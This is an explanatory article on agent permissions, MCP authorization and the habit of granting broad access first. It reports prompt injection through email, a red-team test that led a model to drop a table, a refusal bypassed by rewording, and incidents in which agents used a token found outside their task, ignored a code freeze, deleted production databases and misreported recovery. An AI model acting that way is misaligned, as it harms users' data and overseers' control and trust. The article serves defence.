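# Why AI agent integrations ship with broad access before scoped permissions

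## How an AI agent gets access to other software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other software. An agent connected to a mail account, for example, can clear the inbox, while a chatbot that only writes text can just explain how. The agent acts by calling functions known as tools, such as "read file" or "send email". It gets these tools through an integration, often called a connector, which links it to another service. People now connect agents to email, documents, databases, code repositories and payment accounts. Each connection has permissions that limit how much damage a mistake or an attack can do. Companies have often released these connections with wide access and added narrower permissions later.

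Many integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The MCP host is the AI application that a person uses, and an MCP server is a program that gives the host tools for using another service. A server can run on the user's machine or on a company's computers. Google runs one for Gmail, which it opened as a developer preview on April 22, 2026 (*Gmail API release notes*) and made generally available on November 24 (*Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). Gmail is a convenient example because most readers know what a mailbox holds and Google documents the server's tools and permissions in detail.

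### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their unread mail. The user first has to connect the account once. The host opens Google's sign-in page, where the user proves their identity (authentication). Google then shows the access the host is requesting, and the user accepts or refuses it (authorization). This exchange follows OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one service act in another without handing over a password. If the user accepts, the host receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to later requests. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions. For example, Gmail's `gmail.readonly` scope covers only viewing messages and settings.

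The request itself then runs as follows.

1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` message. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool takes. The host merges the tools from all its servers into one registry that the Model Context Protocol makes available to the model.
2. The model reads the user's request alongside those descriptions and picks a tool, here `search_threads` with a search for unread messages. All it produces is text: a tool's name and some arguments. It has no line to Gmail of its own.
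3. The host turns that text into a `tools/call` message, attaches the token and sends it to the server. It may stop first and ask the user.
4. The server checks the token and calls the mail service, which returns the matching threads.
5. The host adds the result to the text in front of the model. The model picks `get_thread` to fetch the contents, the same steps run again, and the model writes the summary.

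Google's setup guide, *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, describes the same steps of searching, fetching and summarizing to answer a question about a colleague's last email.

The agent chose to use `search_threads` without being told to in advance. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its reading of the conversation. A reviewer can list the functions that ordinary software calls by reading the code its programmer wrote, whereas an agent can call any tool in the registry.

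The fifth step creates the other difficulty because it puts text by strangers in the same stream as the user's instructions, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish which sentences come from someone entitled to give orders. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that an agent will read and then follow. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it, such as an email, which anyone can send. Google advises users not to let their AI application process mail from unverified sources, but that is hard for someone who wants a summary of unread mail.

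Credentials vary considerably between servers. A Google access token expires after an hour, although a host can obtain a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without another sign-in. A static credential is a key or password that works until someone revokes it. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, which its designers added after launch and which remain optional, apply to servers that a host reaches over the web. They require a server to reject any token meant for a different server, so a stolen calendar token should not give access to email. Servers on the user's own machine instead take their credentials from the environment, which is a set of settings a program reads when it starts. A service key that a developer puts there is usually a static credential.

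Many servers also keep the credentials themselves, so the service behind them receives only the server's identity, not that of the agent making the request or the person it is acting for. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found insecure authorization in 2,846 (46.4%). These servers either lacked an authorization check or reused an earlier approval for later calls. When a server reuses an approval, one person's consent can cover any other program able to reach the server. A narrow scope reduces what such a program can do, but the server still can't identify the caller.

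### Four places where a limit can sit

The mail agent can be restricted through the token's scopes, the server's list of tools, the host's approval step, or a sandbox around the process.

Scopes are the most reliable of these for the mail account, because the service enforces them whatever the model does. If the token carries only `gmail.readonly`, a request to send a message fails even if injected text persuaded the model to make it. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server should then return an "insufficient scope" error that names the missing permission, and the host can ask the user for more access. An agent can therefore start with little access and request more as tasks require it. This is a practical form of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs.

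An agent following least privilege is still limited, though, to the scopes a service defines. Gmail has no scope for only unread messages or only mail from the past week. Its `gmail.metadata` scope excludes message bodies, so it can't be used for summaries. Even a carefully built summariser therefore needs `gmail.readonly`, which gives it access to every message in the account.

The list of tools is a separate limit from the token's scopes, and it can allow the agent much less. An earlier version of Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools, none of which could send or delete anything. The same instructions told developers to request the scope `gmail.compose`, which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails." The agent couldn't send email because it had no tool for sending, although its token would have permitted it.

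A limit of that kind lasts as long as the server's operator wants it to. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found on November 26 that the server could search, read, draft and label but not send. A day later Kowalski (2026), in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*, reported that it could send, reply and forward, and the current guide lists 30 tools. The protocol lets a server notify hosts when its tools change, after which the host refreshes the registry and the model has new abilities. A user who connected an account under a short list may later have an agent with a longer one. (In Google's case the current instructions also request a wider scope, `gmail.modify`, so some of the new tools may have needed fresh consent.)

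An approval step makes a tool call wait until a person allows it. The Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for consent, but its rules on tools state only that a human "SHOULD" be able to deny a call, which in standards language is a recommendation that developers need not follow. Google has added its own check in the server. Before a sensitive action such as sending mail, the server holds the call and returns a form. The host shows the form to the user and repeats the call with the answer. For hosts that can't display such forms, Google provides a second address with fewer tools. The check still relies on the host to show the form to a person and on the person to read it, which people do less carefully as the number of prompts grows.

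A sandbox works at a lower level, restricting which files a running program may open, which network addresses it may contact and which other programs it may start. It matters most for servers on the user's own machine, where tools can run commands, alter source code or capture the screen, among other actions inventoried by Huang and colleagues. In the mail example, a sandbox could keep the host from contacting anything except the model provider and Google's server, so a hijacked agent could not post the mailbox to a stranger's website. It would do little to protect the mailbox itself, because requests to read a message and requests to trash one go to the same address, and a filter based only on addresses can't distinguish them.

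### Two grants for the same task

An agent can summarize unread mail using a token that carries `gmail.readonly` or one that carries Gmail's full-mailbox scope, which lets an application "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email". The summary is the same with either token, so when nothing goes wrong, the user has no way to notice which one the agent holds.

The table assumes that no other limit is in place.

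| | Grant that only reads | Grant that reads, sends and deletes |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes an error | It leaves out or misreports a message, opens mail the task did not need, or repeats private details in the summary | It can also reply to the wrong person, send an unfinished draft, or permanently delete mail it took for junk |
| An email contains a prompt injection | The attacker can falsify the summary or have the agent search old mail for secrets; the secrets leak if some other tool can carry them out | The attacker can also have the agent forward private mail, write to the user's contacts in the user's name, and delete the evidence |

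Much of the difference is whether the user can recover from a mistake. Someone who doubts a summary can check the inbox, but they can't take back a message that has reached its recipient, and the full-mailbox scope allows deletion that skips the trash. Google advises developers to request that scope only if their application needs this kind of deletion, and offers `gmail.modify` for everything else. Even `gmail.modify` gives far too much access to an agent that only summarises, since it includes sending.

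The risk of a mail permission, even a read-only one, depends on what else the agent can reach. As the lower left cell of the table suggests, read access is enough for a leak if the agent has another way to send data out, such as a tool that posts to a website or edits a shared document. Microsoft warned in July 2026 guidance that when an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each integration can look low-risk, but the agent can still combine them into actions that no one authorized as a whole.

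A developer can reasonably choose the second grant, because a user who has just read a summary may want to answer one of the messages, and the broad token lets the agent do so without another consent screen. An approval step before each send would catch many of the bad outcomes in the right-hand column. Google's review rules also give developers little reason to choose the narrower grant. Google places both scopes in its "restricted" class, which has the heaviest verification requirements, so a developer who asks only to read still faces them.

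### Broad access first

Users often get broad access by default. Workato, which sells software for automating office work, has a Gmail connection that requests permission to read, compose and send mail unless the customer names specific scopes, according to its *Gmail MCP server*. In a forum thread titled *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the automation tool n8n had limited a Google project to read-only access and could not connect, because n8n's built-in credential also required `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose`. Other users advised building a custom credential by hand.

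Microsoft describes a similar pattern inside companies. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first use looks read-only. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants wider access than intended instead of redesigning the role. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, traces part of the problem to how agents work. An agent can use only the tools and data it has been told about, so developers tend to expose everything, including what a given request does not need. These examples don't show how common the problem is, but they raise the question of why broad access ships first when narrower access would do the job.

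The lag is the time between releasing a capability and releasing usable limits on it. An example from before language-model agents is Gmail's interface for outside software, which Google made public on June 25, 2014. Nine months later, on March 31, 2015, Google added scopes for labels and for inserting messages, explaining that they were for apps "that don't need full mailbox data access". It added the metadata scope on November 1, 2016, more than two years after launch. Before these scopes were available, some applications had wider access than they needed because Google had not yet offered anything narrower.

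The word "usable" matters in that definition. Google would have accepted a read-only scope from the n8n user, but n8n's ordinary connection screen offered no way to choose it. The lag for read-only access had ended if measured by what Google supported, but it continued for anyone without the skill to build a custom credential.

Google, by contrast, first released a narrow version of its own MCP server for Gmail. The April 2026 preview could read, draft and label emails, but not send them. Google added sending about seven months later, and the guide that now lists it also describes server-side approval before a message goes out. A company can evidently release the narrow version first, at least when it runs both the mail service and the server. However, the scope Google requested before it added sending already covered it.

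## What studies and incidents show about excess access

Gmail's missing scopes and n8n's wide default are single cases. To learn how common such cases are, researchers have read the code of public MCP projects and scanned the internet for running servers. Most of this work covers what developers publish. Agents' access inside companies is harder to observe, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from incidents that those involved chose to describe.

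### How often a tool call waits for a person

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, July 2026) examined the code of 1,723 open-source applications that connect a model to MCP servers. Of these, 90.8% log at least part of the MCP activity and 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% hold a tool call until the user approves it.

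Of these controls, only the approval step shows a person each call before it runs. A log helps someone reconstruct what happened. A switch lets the user disable a tool such as "send email" in advance, but once the tool is on, the model can send any message to anyone. The most common arrangement, in 40.0% of the applications, is a log and a switch with no approval step. Another 20.0% have neither a switch nor an approval step, so the model's request is enough to run any tool the server offers, and 3.5% of all the applications have none of the three controls. NextChat, a chat application, for instance, passes the model's request straight to the server and logs it. ChatMCP, a similar program, first opens a dialog that the user has to answer.

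The authors built the sample by running 46 searches on the code-hosting site GitHub and dropping very small repositories and those with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). OpenAI's gpt-5 then separated the applications from servers, programming kits and documentation. The authors read 50 applications by hand to define the categories and used a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, for the rest. Because a repository can hold thousands of files, a script counted words such as "approval" and "permission" in each file and selected up to 20 files, preferring those that mention MCP. The model read these files and labeled each control "yes", "no" or "Unsure". The authors resolved most of the "Unsure" cases themselves.

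The researchers checked the model's answers twice. On the 50 applications they had read by hand, it gave the right label 98.3% of the time, but they had also drawn the categories from those applications and used ten of them to help choose the model. In a second check of 30 randomly chosen applications, accuracy was 96.5% overall and 93.1% for the weakest category. Errors at that category's rate could change the 37.2% figure by about seven points at most, although 30 applications are few for estimating an error rate. The human labels were not fully consistent either. When two of the researchers labelled 29 applications separately, they agreed on 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the category, before discussing their differences.

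The 37.2% figure is good evidence that open-source developers often leave approval out, but it doesn't measure the share of all agent actions that run unapproved. The study looked for an approval step in the code and didn't observe anyone using it. The application 5ire has one, for example, but its dialog lets the user allow a tool "always", after which that tool runs without further approval. On the other hand, nearly a third of the sample consists of developer tools and infrastructure, some of which may reasonably leave approval to another application. The study also counts each project once, regardless of how many users it has, and doesn't include closed-source commercial assistants.

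Agents' actions have become more consequential. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers by whether they read data, reason about it or act on something outside the agent. Action tools, such as those that edit files, send email or move money, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

"Use" here means package downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. A download records an installation, such as adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, but doesn't show whether the agent ever called the tool. Download counts also leave out remote servers and the connectors built into commercial chatbots. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools, and 14 people who each labelled 100 tools agreed with it 81% of the time on this question. Software work accounts for 90% of downloads,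 so the trend describes programmers much better than it does office workers.

Only 36% of the published tools can act, so the 65% depends more on which servers people install than on which exist. Much of the growth comes from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to limit with a list of permitted tools, because a single "click" function can do whatever the page on the screen allows.

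An agent that edits files needs permission to edit them, so an action tool isn't excess access in itself. But the rise in action tools makes a missing approval step more dangerous. Some organisations use a step limit instead. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This stops an agent from going wrong for hours but is of little use against a single destructive call.

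### Credentials that allow more than the code does

Excess access is easier to measure in databases because their permissions correspond closely to operations. In SQL, the language most databases use, `SELECT` reads data, `INSERT` adds rows and `DROP` can remove a whole table. An administrator can create an account that can use `SELECT` but not `INSERT` or `DROP`.

*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used this correspondence to study 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases. The researchers started with 10,862 server records in two public collections, found 272 servers that used SQL databases and retrieved all but 18. For each server, they compared the privileges requested in its setup instructions with the operations in its code. They sorted both into three classes: reading, changing data, and administration (changes to the database's structure and accounts). A server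 counted as over-provisioned if the requested privileges were in a higher class than the operations in its code.

By that test, 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%) were over-provisioned. The instructions for 47 servers specify root, superuser or "ALL PRIVILEGES" access, though 31 of those servers only read and insert data. One server's instructions recommend a superuser account for code that reads three tables of metadata. The code of 46 servers (18.1%) contained database passwords or complete connection strings. Anyone can read a password in a public repository, and it may remain in the project's history after it is deleted from the current version.

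The 81.5% figure is based on setup instructions, which users don't always follow. A careful administrator will create a read-only account whatever the setup page recommends, while a hurried one may paste in a credential broader than the page requests. The method could also overcount, because it leaves out queries that exist only when the program runs. Many database servers offer a general query tool that forwards whatever SQL the model writes, so a server whose users expect it to change data could look as if it only needed to read. Ma and colleagues don't report an accuracy check for this comparison. They also got only 123 of the 254 servers to work, because the others had incomplete code, missing dependencies or requirements that the test machine couldn't meet, so some of the sample probably has few real users. Even with a generous allowance for error, developers commonly tell people to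 grant more access than the published code needs.

To demonstrate what such a grant permits, the researchers gave a reporting server a credential with administrative rights and placed hostile text in the model's context. The model produced a `DROP TABLE` command, and the database ran it, deleting a table of names and email addresses. The audit log showed an ordinary command from an authorised account. In a second run, the researchers kept the same credential but had the operating system restrict the server's process to reading. Reports still worked, and the `DROP` failed. In wider tests, this check reduced the median number of queries handled per second by 13.6%. A read-only database account would have stopped the same command without the extra software, provided someone had created one for that server.

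An older study, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), scanned 2,562 MCP applications from an online directory for calls to sensitive functions. It found network functions in 1,438 applications, file functions in 613, and system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237. The paper labels these as threats, which is too strong without comparing them with what each application needs, because a server that fetches the weather has to use the network. The counts do show how much of the early ecosystem relied on powerful functions at a time when, according to the paper, servers typically ran on users' machines with little isolation.

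Three researchers at Shandong University worked on both of these papers and on the study by Huang and colleagues, which found insecure authorization in 46.4% of servers. The three results are consistent with each other, but they come from overlapping teams and overlapping kinds of public code, so independent replication would add more than another survey by the same group.

### Servers that anyone can reach

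Unlike reading a repository, a network scan can establish whether anyone runs the program. Censys, a company that maps the computers reachable on the public internet, reports in *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) that it had found 12,520 MCP services by April 28. Its scanner connected to each one without logging in and queried what it offered, and 11,379 listed at least one tool.

Censys sorted the services by matching patterns in their tool names. It counted 1,056 that appeared to offer database queries and 687 that appeared to control the system they ran on. About 90 had tools with names like `run_command` or `shell_exec`. By May 6 the total had passed 21,000. Censys had begun collecting the data less than two weeks earlier, so at least some of that increase probably came from the scanner finding existing servers.

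The scan doesn't show how many of these services were dangerous, because Censys never ran a tool. A function called `shell_exec` might do nothing, or it might require a credential when called. A service named "prod-corp-mcp-server" advertised production database settings and what looked like API keys across 18 hosts, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot (a trap that security researchers set for attackers) or a made-up test. Other services may be public on purpose. The most common services by name include news readers and a weather server, which may have nothing to protect.

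Wiz, a cloud security company, went further in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* by calling some of the tools. It found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in its data, and about one in six of those environments exposed a server to the internet. Around 70% of the exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, around 42% returned real data, and around 10% led to a sensitive system. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance, and another gave access to an internal issue tracker that held security cases.

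The drop from 42% to 10% shows that much of what these servers provide isn't secret, and Wiz notes that many allow anonymous access by design. Wiz gives rounded percentages without saying how many servers it tested, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Its researchers also avoided tools that write or delete data, for fear of causing damage, so the most destructive functions remain unconfirmed. Wiz and Censys both have a commercial interest in the problem because they sell ways to find exposed systems.

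Wiz worried most about servers that required no login but stored a key to another system. Such a server uses its key to fetch data for any caller. Requiring a login or narrowing the key's access would reduce the harm, and a narrower key limits the damage even when the login fails. In one test, the server's tool was itself a language-model agent. It refused a direct request for cloud credentials, but returned temporary ones when the researchers described the request as checking a role. If the server's key had not given access to those credentials, the agent could not have returned them under either wording.

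Popular projects have similar faults. In a preliminary look at 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars each, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. In a test on 100 projects, the automated checker behind their larger count of 46.4% recognised 92.3% of authorization checks in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript. If a missed check makes a secure server look insecure, that count may be somewhat high.

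The two scanning companies disagree about which protocol version most servers use. Censys reports that 89.4% of services used the version dated March 26, 2025, and only 8.3% used the original from November 2024. Wiz reports that nearly all of the exposed servers it found still used the original. The March 2025 version introduced the protocol's optional authorization rules, and Wiz partly attributes the servers' lack of a login to the older version.

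The versions the scanners proposed may explain some of the gap. When a host connects to an MCP server, it proposes a protocol version, and the server replies with the same one if it supports it. A scanner that proposes the 2024 version will therefore get "2024" back from many servers that also support later ones. Censys describes the March 2025 version as the latest stable one, although the protocol's designers had published two more by the time of the scan. If its scanner proposed that version, a high count for it would be unsurprising. The conflict remains unresolved because neither company says what it proposed, and they may also have looked at different servers. In any case, a server can support the newer version without requiring a login, and Censys found thousands that do.

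### Two deleted databases

The scans found access that someone could misuse. In two well-documented cases, an agent with too much access deleted a live database without an attacker's involvement. These cases can help identify which limit would have mattered, but not how often such deletions happen, because they became public through the customers' own posts.

The first incident happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, described it a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a Railway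 token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, which took nine seconds to erase the production database and the backups stored on the same volume.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data, and its customers had to handle Saturday's pickups without records of recent bookings. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway later recovered the data. The two accounts agree about the token and the request but conflict over whether Crane could have had a narrower token.

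Crane wrote that Railway didn't scope tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that Railway had narrower types, including tokens for a single workspace or project, but conceded that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, also lists a token restricted to a single environment. Railway therefore appears to be right about environments and projects. But these types limit access by workspace, project or environment, so Crane's complaint about operations still holds. Apart from the permissions that users grant to outside apps through OAuth, neither Railway's account nor its documentation describes a token that could only change domains.

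A domain-only token would have prevented the deletion wherever the agent found it. A staging-only token would also have protected the production volume, but it would not have worked if Crane needed to manage the domains of his live service. For that he would have needed a production token, which would also have covered the database. A workspace token would still have allowed the deletion if the database was in that workspace. A read-only token would have blocked the deletion, but also the domain changes.

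Restricting the agent's MCP tools wouldn't have helped either, because the agent didn't use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. It sent the request from the command line with `curl`, a standard program for contacting web services. An approval step could have stopped the request only if it covered such commands. A sandbox could have kept the agent from opening the unrelated file or from contacting Railway.

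Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane says that his project had explicit safety rules and that Cursor's own instructions forbade destructive commands. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but the model wrote it after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The request itself is stronger evidence. Railway accepted it because the token was valid.

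After the PocketOS incident, Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on volume deletion to its programming interface, as *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1. The web dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the interface erased them at once. Another customer had run into this difference less than two weeks before the incident. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a user asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, and a Railway employee answered that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent. The delay makes a mistaken deletion recoverable, but it doesn't narrow what a token permits.

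The second case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build and publish software by instructing an agent. SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, had spent nine days building an application there when the agent deleted its production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was to change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025).

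The agent's excess access came from the platform's design. Replit gave each application one database for both development and live customers, and SaaStr hadn't realised this. The agent needed broad rights over a development database because building an application means creating tables, filling them with test data and deleting them. With a single database, those rights also covered the live records.

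A separate production database that the agent couldn't reach would have prevented the loss. A read-only credential would also have prevented it, but the agent couldn't have built the application with one. Letting the agent change data but not the database's structure would have been a poor compromise, since it could still have deleted every row in a table. Requiring approval before each destructive command might have worked, but SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work with the agent, and a person could stop reading the prompts in that time. Replit didn't enforce the freeze, which was only an instruction.

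Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on July 20 that such a deletion "should never be possible" (post reproduced in SFist, 2025). He said that over that weekend the company had started automatically separating development and production databases. The company also announced better recovery and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

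Replit now documents a production database separate from the development one. On its current database service, Replit creates the production database when a user publishes an application, if the development database contains data. Users with development databases on the older service have to turn on the production database in the publishing settings.

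## How the Model Context Protocol added authorization after launch

Replit and Railway could change their own products directly, but a new rule in the Model Context Protocol has no effect until the developers of hosts and servers build it into their software. The protocol's designers have published five versions, each named by its date. The first did not include authorization, and the other four added it in stages over twenty months.

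### A local program with its user's rights

Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on November 25, 2024, with version 2024-11-05. The protocol's *Overview* (2024) said that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and that its designers were considering ways to add them. Until the specification covered them, hosts and servers could agree on their own arrangements.

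David Soria Parra, who created the protocol at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, explained why it launched without authorization in the Stack Overflow podcast interview *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026). The first version worked only on the user's own machine. The host started the server as an ordinary program and exchanged text with it through standard input and output (stdio), a channel between programs on the same computer. A program started this way has the user's rights and can already open the user's files, so a login between host and server would protect very little.

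In a GitHub discussion titled *Authentication*, an early user also called authentication for local servers "essentially a solved problem", because a developer could put the credentials straight into the server. Someone replying for the project said the team had thought about authentication, but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet".

This reasoning is sound for a program's access to the computer it runs on, but weaker for a local server that holds a key to a remote service, because the service can limit what the key allows no matter what the program can do locally. It also assumes that trusting a program means trusting every call the model makes to it. A user can fully trust a file server's developer and still not want a prompt injection to make the model call the server's delete function.

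The first published version of the Model Context Protocol, 2024-11-05, already included a way to reach servers over the web, though the second version replaced it, so "local only" doesn't quite describe the first version either. People used the original method. In the same GitHub discussion, a commenter who had wanted to share a hosted server with a team reported that the only immediate answer was to put a proxy in front of it. Once a server is on the web, the person connecting may be a stranger, so the argument about the user's own rights no longer applies.

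### Four rounds of additions

Soria Parra, who posts on GitHub as dsp-ant (2025), proposed an authorization scheme on January 8, 2025, six weeks after launch. He based it on an outside contributor's draft and described it as "optional but standardized". He merged it three weeks later, and it came out in version 2025-03-26 of the protocol.

That version used OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of OAuth, for servers that a host reaches over the web. OAuth needs an authorization server, which checks the user's identity, asks for consent and issues the token. In the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the MCP server acted as its own authorization server, although developers could use a separate service. A developer who followed the example to connect a calendar therefore had to run a login system as well. *Authorization* mentioned scopes only in a table of error codes and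 didn't advise hosts on which ones to request.

The March version also introduced labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. A host can use them to decide when to stop and ask the user. The server's developer writes the labels, and they only describe the tool without restricting it, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete data.

In his review of the January proposal, Jared Hanson had advised against having the MCP server both hold the data and issue tokens. He recommended treating it as a resource server, which holds the data and accepts tokens that another service issues. The example in the March version still combined the two roles. Twelve days after that version came out, localden (2025) proposed moving token issuing to an external identity provider as the "golden path". Version 2025-06-18 separated the roles. This helped companies, which already run systems that record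 who works for them and what each person may open. The episode notes to Latent Space's *One Year of MCP*, a podcast with Soria Parra and others, describe the March version as not ready for enterprises and credit the June version with fixing that.

The June version also introduced a rule that ties each token to one server, which the host must name when it requests the token. Hosts connect to many servers, some written by strangers, and the protocol's stated purpose for the rule is to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens. The rule limits where a token works, but not what an agent can do with it at the right server.

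The Model Context Protocol did not address scopes properly until version 2025-11-25, exactly a year after launch. That version added incremental scope consent, in which a server identifies a missing scope and the host prompts the user to grant it. It also introduced an extension that lets employers manage their staff's connections centrally.

Version 2026-07-28, which is still current, made six changes to authorization. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) finds no fundamentally new concepts among them, and most concern which authorization server a host is dealing with. A host with many connections uses several authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. During a login, the host receives a short-lived code that it exchanges for a token. In a mix-up attack, the attacker misleads the host about which server issued the code, so the host sends a legitimate server's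 code to the attacker's server.

Under the new rules, the host records which issuer it expects before the login starts, then compares it with the issuer named in the response and rejects the response if the two differ. If the response includes no issuer and the authorization server never advertised that it would include one, the host proceeds. The defence therefore depends on authorization servers that MCP's designers don't run. The designers expect to make naming the issuer mandatory in a later version.

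The July version also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, which the March 2025 text had strongly recommended. OAuth mostly assumes that the two sides know each other in advance, as Soria Parra told Stack Overflow, whereas MCP is supposed to let any host connect to any server. Dynamic registration addressed this by letting a host register itself with an authorization server it had no prior connection to. But some authorization servers don't accept such registrations, so developers who used one had to build a proxy that accepted them and translated tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) describes this work as complex and error-prone. Under the replacement, a host's identifier is a web address where it publishes a description of itself. Dynamic registration still works for now, but the designers plan to remove it.

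A change outside the authorization rules also helps with permissions. Since June 2025 a server has been able to ask the user a question during a tool call, but only if the connection stayed open. The July 2026 version removed that requirement by having the host repeat the call with the user's answer, as it does for Google's Gmail server. Supabase, a database hosting company, said in the release post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) that this would let its server ask before running a query that deletes data, which had been hard to do with its existing design.

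### What the current text requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification for version 2026-07-28 still makes authorization "OPTIONAL". Web servers that support authorization should follow the specification. Stdio servers should not follow it and should instead take their credentials from the environment. Neither rule has changed since March 2025.

For a local server, that instruction usually means a static credential. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) collects the setup instructions for three official servers. Grafana's server takes a service account token and GitHub's takes a personal access token, both from the environment, while Stripe's takes a secret key on the command line. A user can supply a key with narrow permissions if the service offers one, but the protocol has no part in that choice.

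Leaving authorization optional is defensible, since a public weather server has nothing to protect and a login adds little to a local program that nobody else can reach. But authorization is also optional for a web server that holds a key to a payment account. A buyer who knows that a product supports MCP still doesn't know whether it checks who is calling. The thousands of servers that listed their tools to Censys's scanner without a login may all have complied with the protocol.

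When a server supports authorization, the host should request only the scopes it needs at the first login. The server should specify those scopes when it rejects the host's first request. If it doesn't, the host should request every scope in the server's published `scopes_supported` list. If there is no such list, the host leaves scopes out of the login request.

The weak point is the `scopes_supported` list. The specification describes it as "intended to represent the minimal set of scopes necessary for basic functionality" but doesn't require this, and the name suggests listing everything the server supports. If a developer does that and also forgets to name scopes in the refusal, a compliant host will request full access before the agent has done anything. The host could ask for less, but it may not have seen the server's tools yet and has little basis for choosing.

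### A token that grows

Suppose a file-storage server has three scopes: `files:read`, `files:write` and `files:delete`. (The specification uses the first two in its examples.) A user asks an agent to read a report, correct a date in it, delete an old draft, and then read another file.

The host connects without a token, and the server refuses with an error that names `files:read`. The user consents, and the agent reads the report. When the agent tries to save the correction, the server returns an "insufficient scope" error naming `files:write`. The host must then request a new token with all the scopes it has requested so far plus those in the error. The same happens at the deletion.

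| What the agent does | Scope the server names | Scopes the host requests | Scopes on the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | `files:read` | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Corrects the date | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Deletes the old draft | `files:delete` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` |
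| Reads another file | None, because the call succeeds | None | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` |

In the last row, the agent is only reading again, but its token still allows it to delete because the step-up procedure has no step for giving a scope back.

The specification calls for the union because the host would otherwise lose permissions the user has already granted. Soormally describes this happening in a test in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. His company, WunderGraph, had built a server with separate scopes for reading and changing employee records, and he tested it with the example host from the official TypeScript software development kit (SDK), a code library for building hosts and servers. The host started with the read scope. When it needed the write scope, it requested that scope alone, and the new token no longer allowed reading. The next read failed, so the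 host requested the read scope alone and lost the write scope. This repeated in an endless loop, with the browser opening for consent each time.

The November 2025 text contributed to this by telling hosts to treat the scopes in an error as "authoritative for satisfying the current request," which could mean either that the call needed those scopes or that the host should request nothing else. It also recommended that servers repeat the scopes the host already had, which requires a server to inspect each token and makes the error a poor description of what the call needs. Soormally asked the designers to make hosts responsible for accumulating scopes, and the July 2026 version did.

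The union rule still improves on requesting everything at the start. A session that only reads never gets permission to write, and the user sees each increase. The benefit shrinks as the session gets longer. Tabata describes the rule as part of a clearer framework for long-running agent work that may span several systems, but a token is also likely to accumulate the most scopes in that kind of work. If the host also holds a refresh token, the enlarged permission can outlast any single access token. A host could instead keep separate tokens and use the one that can delete only for deletions. The specification allows this by letting hosts handle scope errors in "other, appropriate ways", but it describes only the union.

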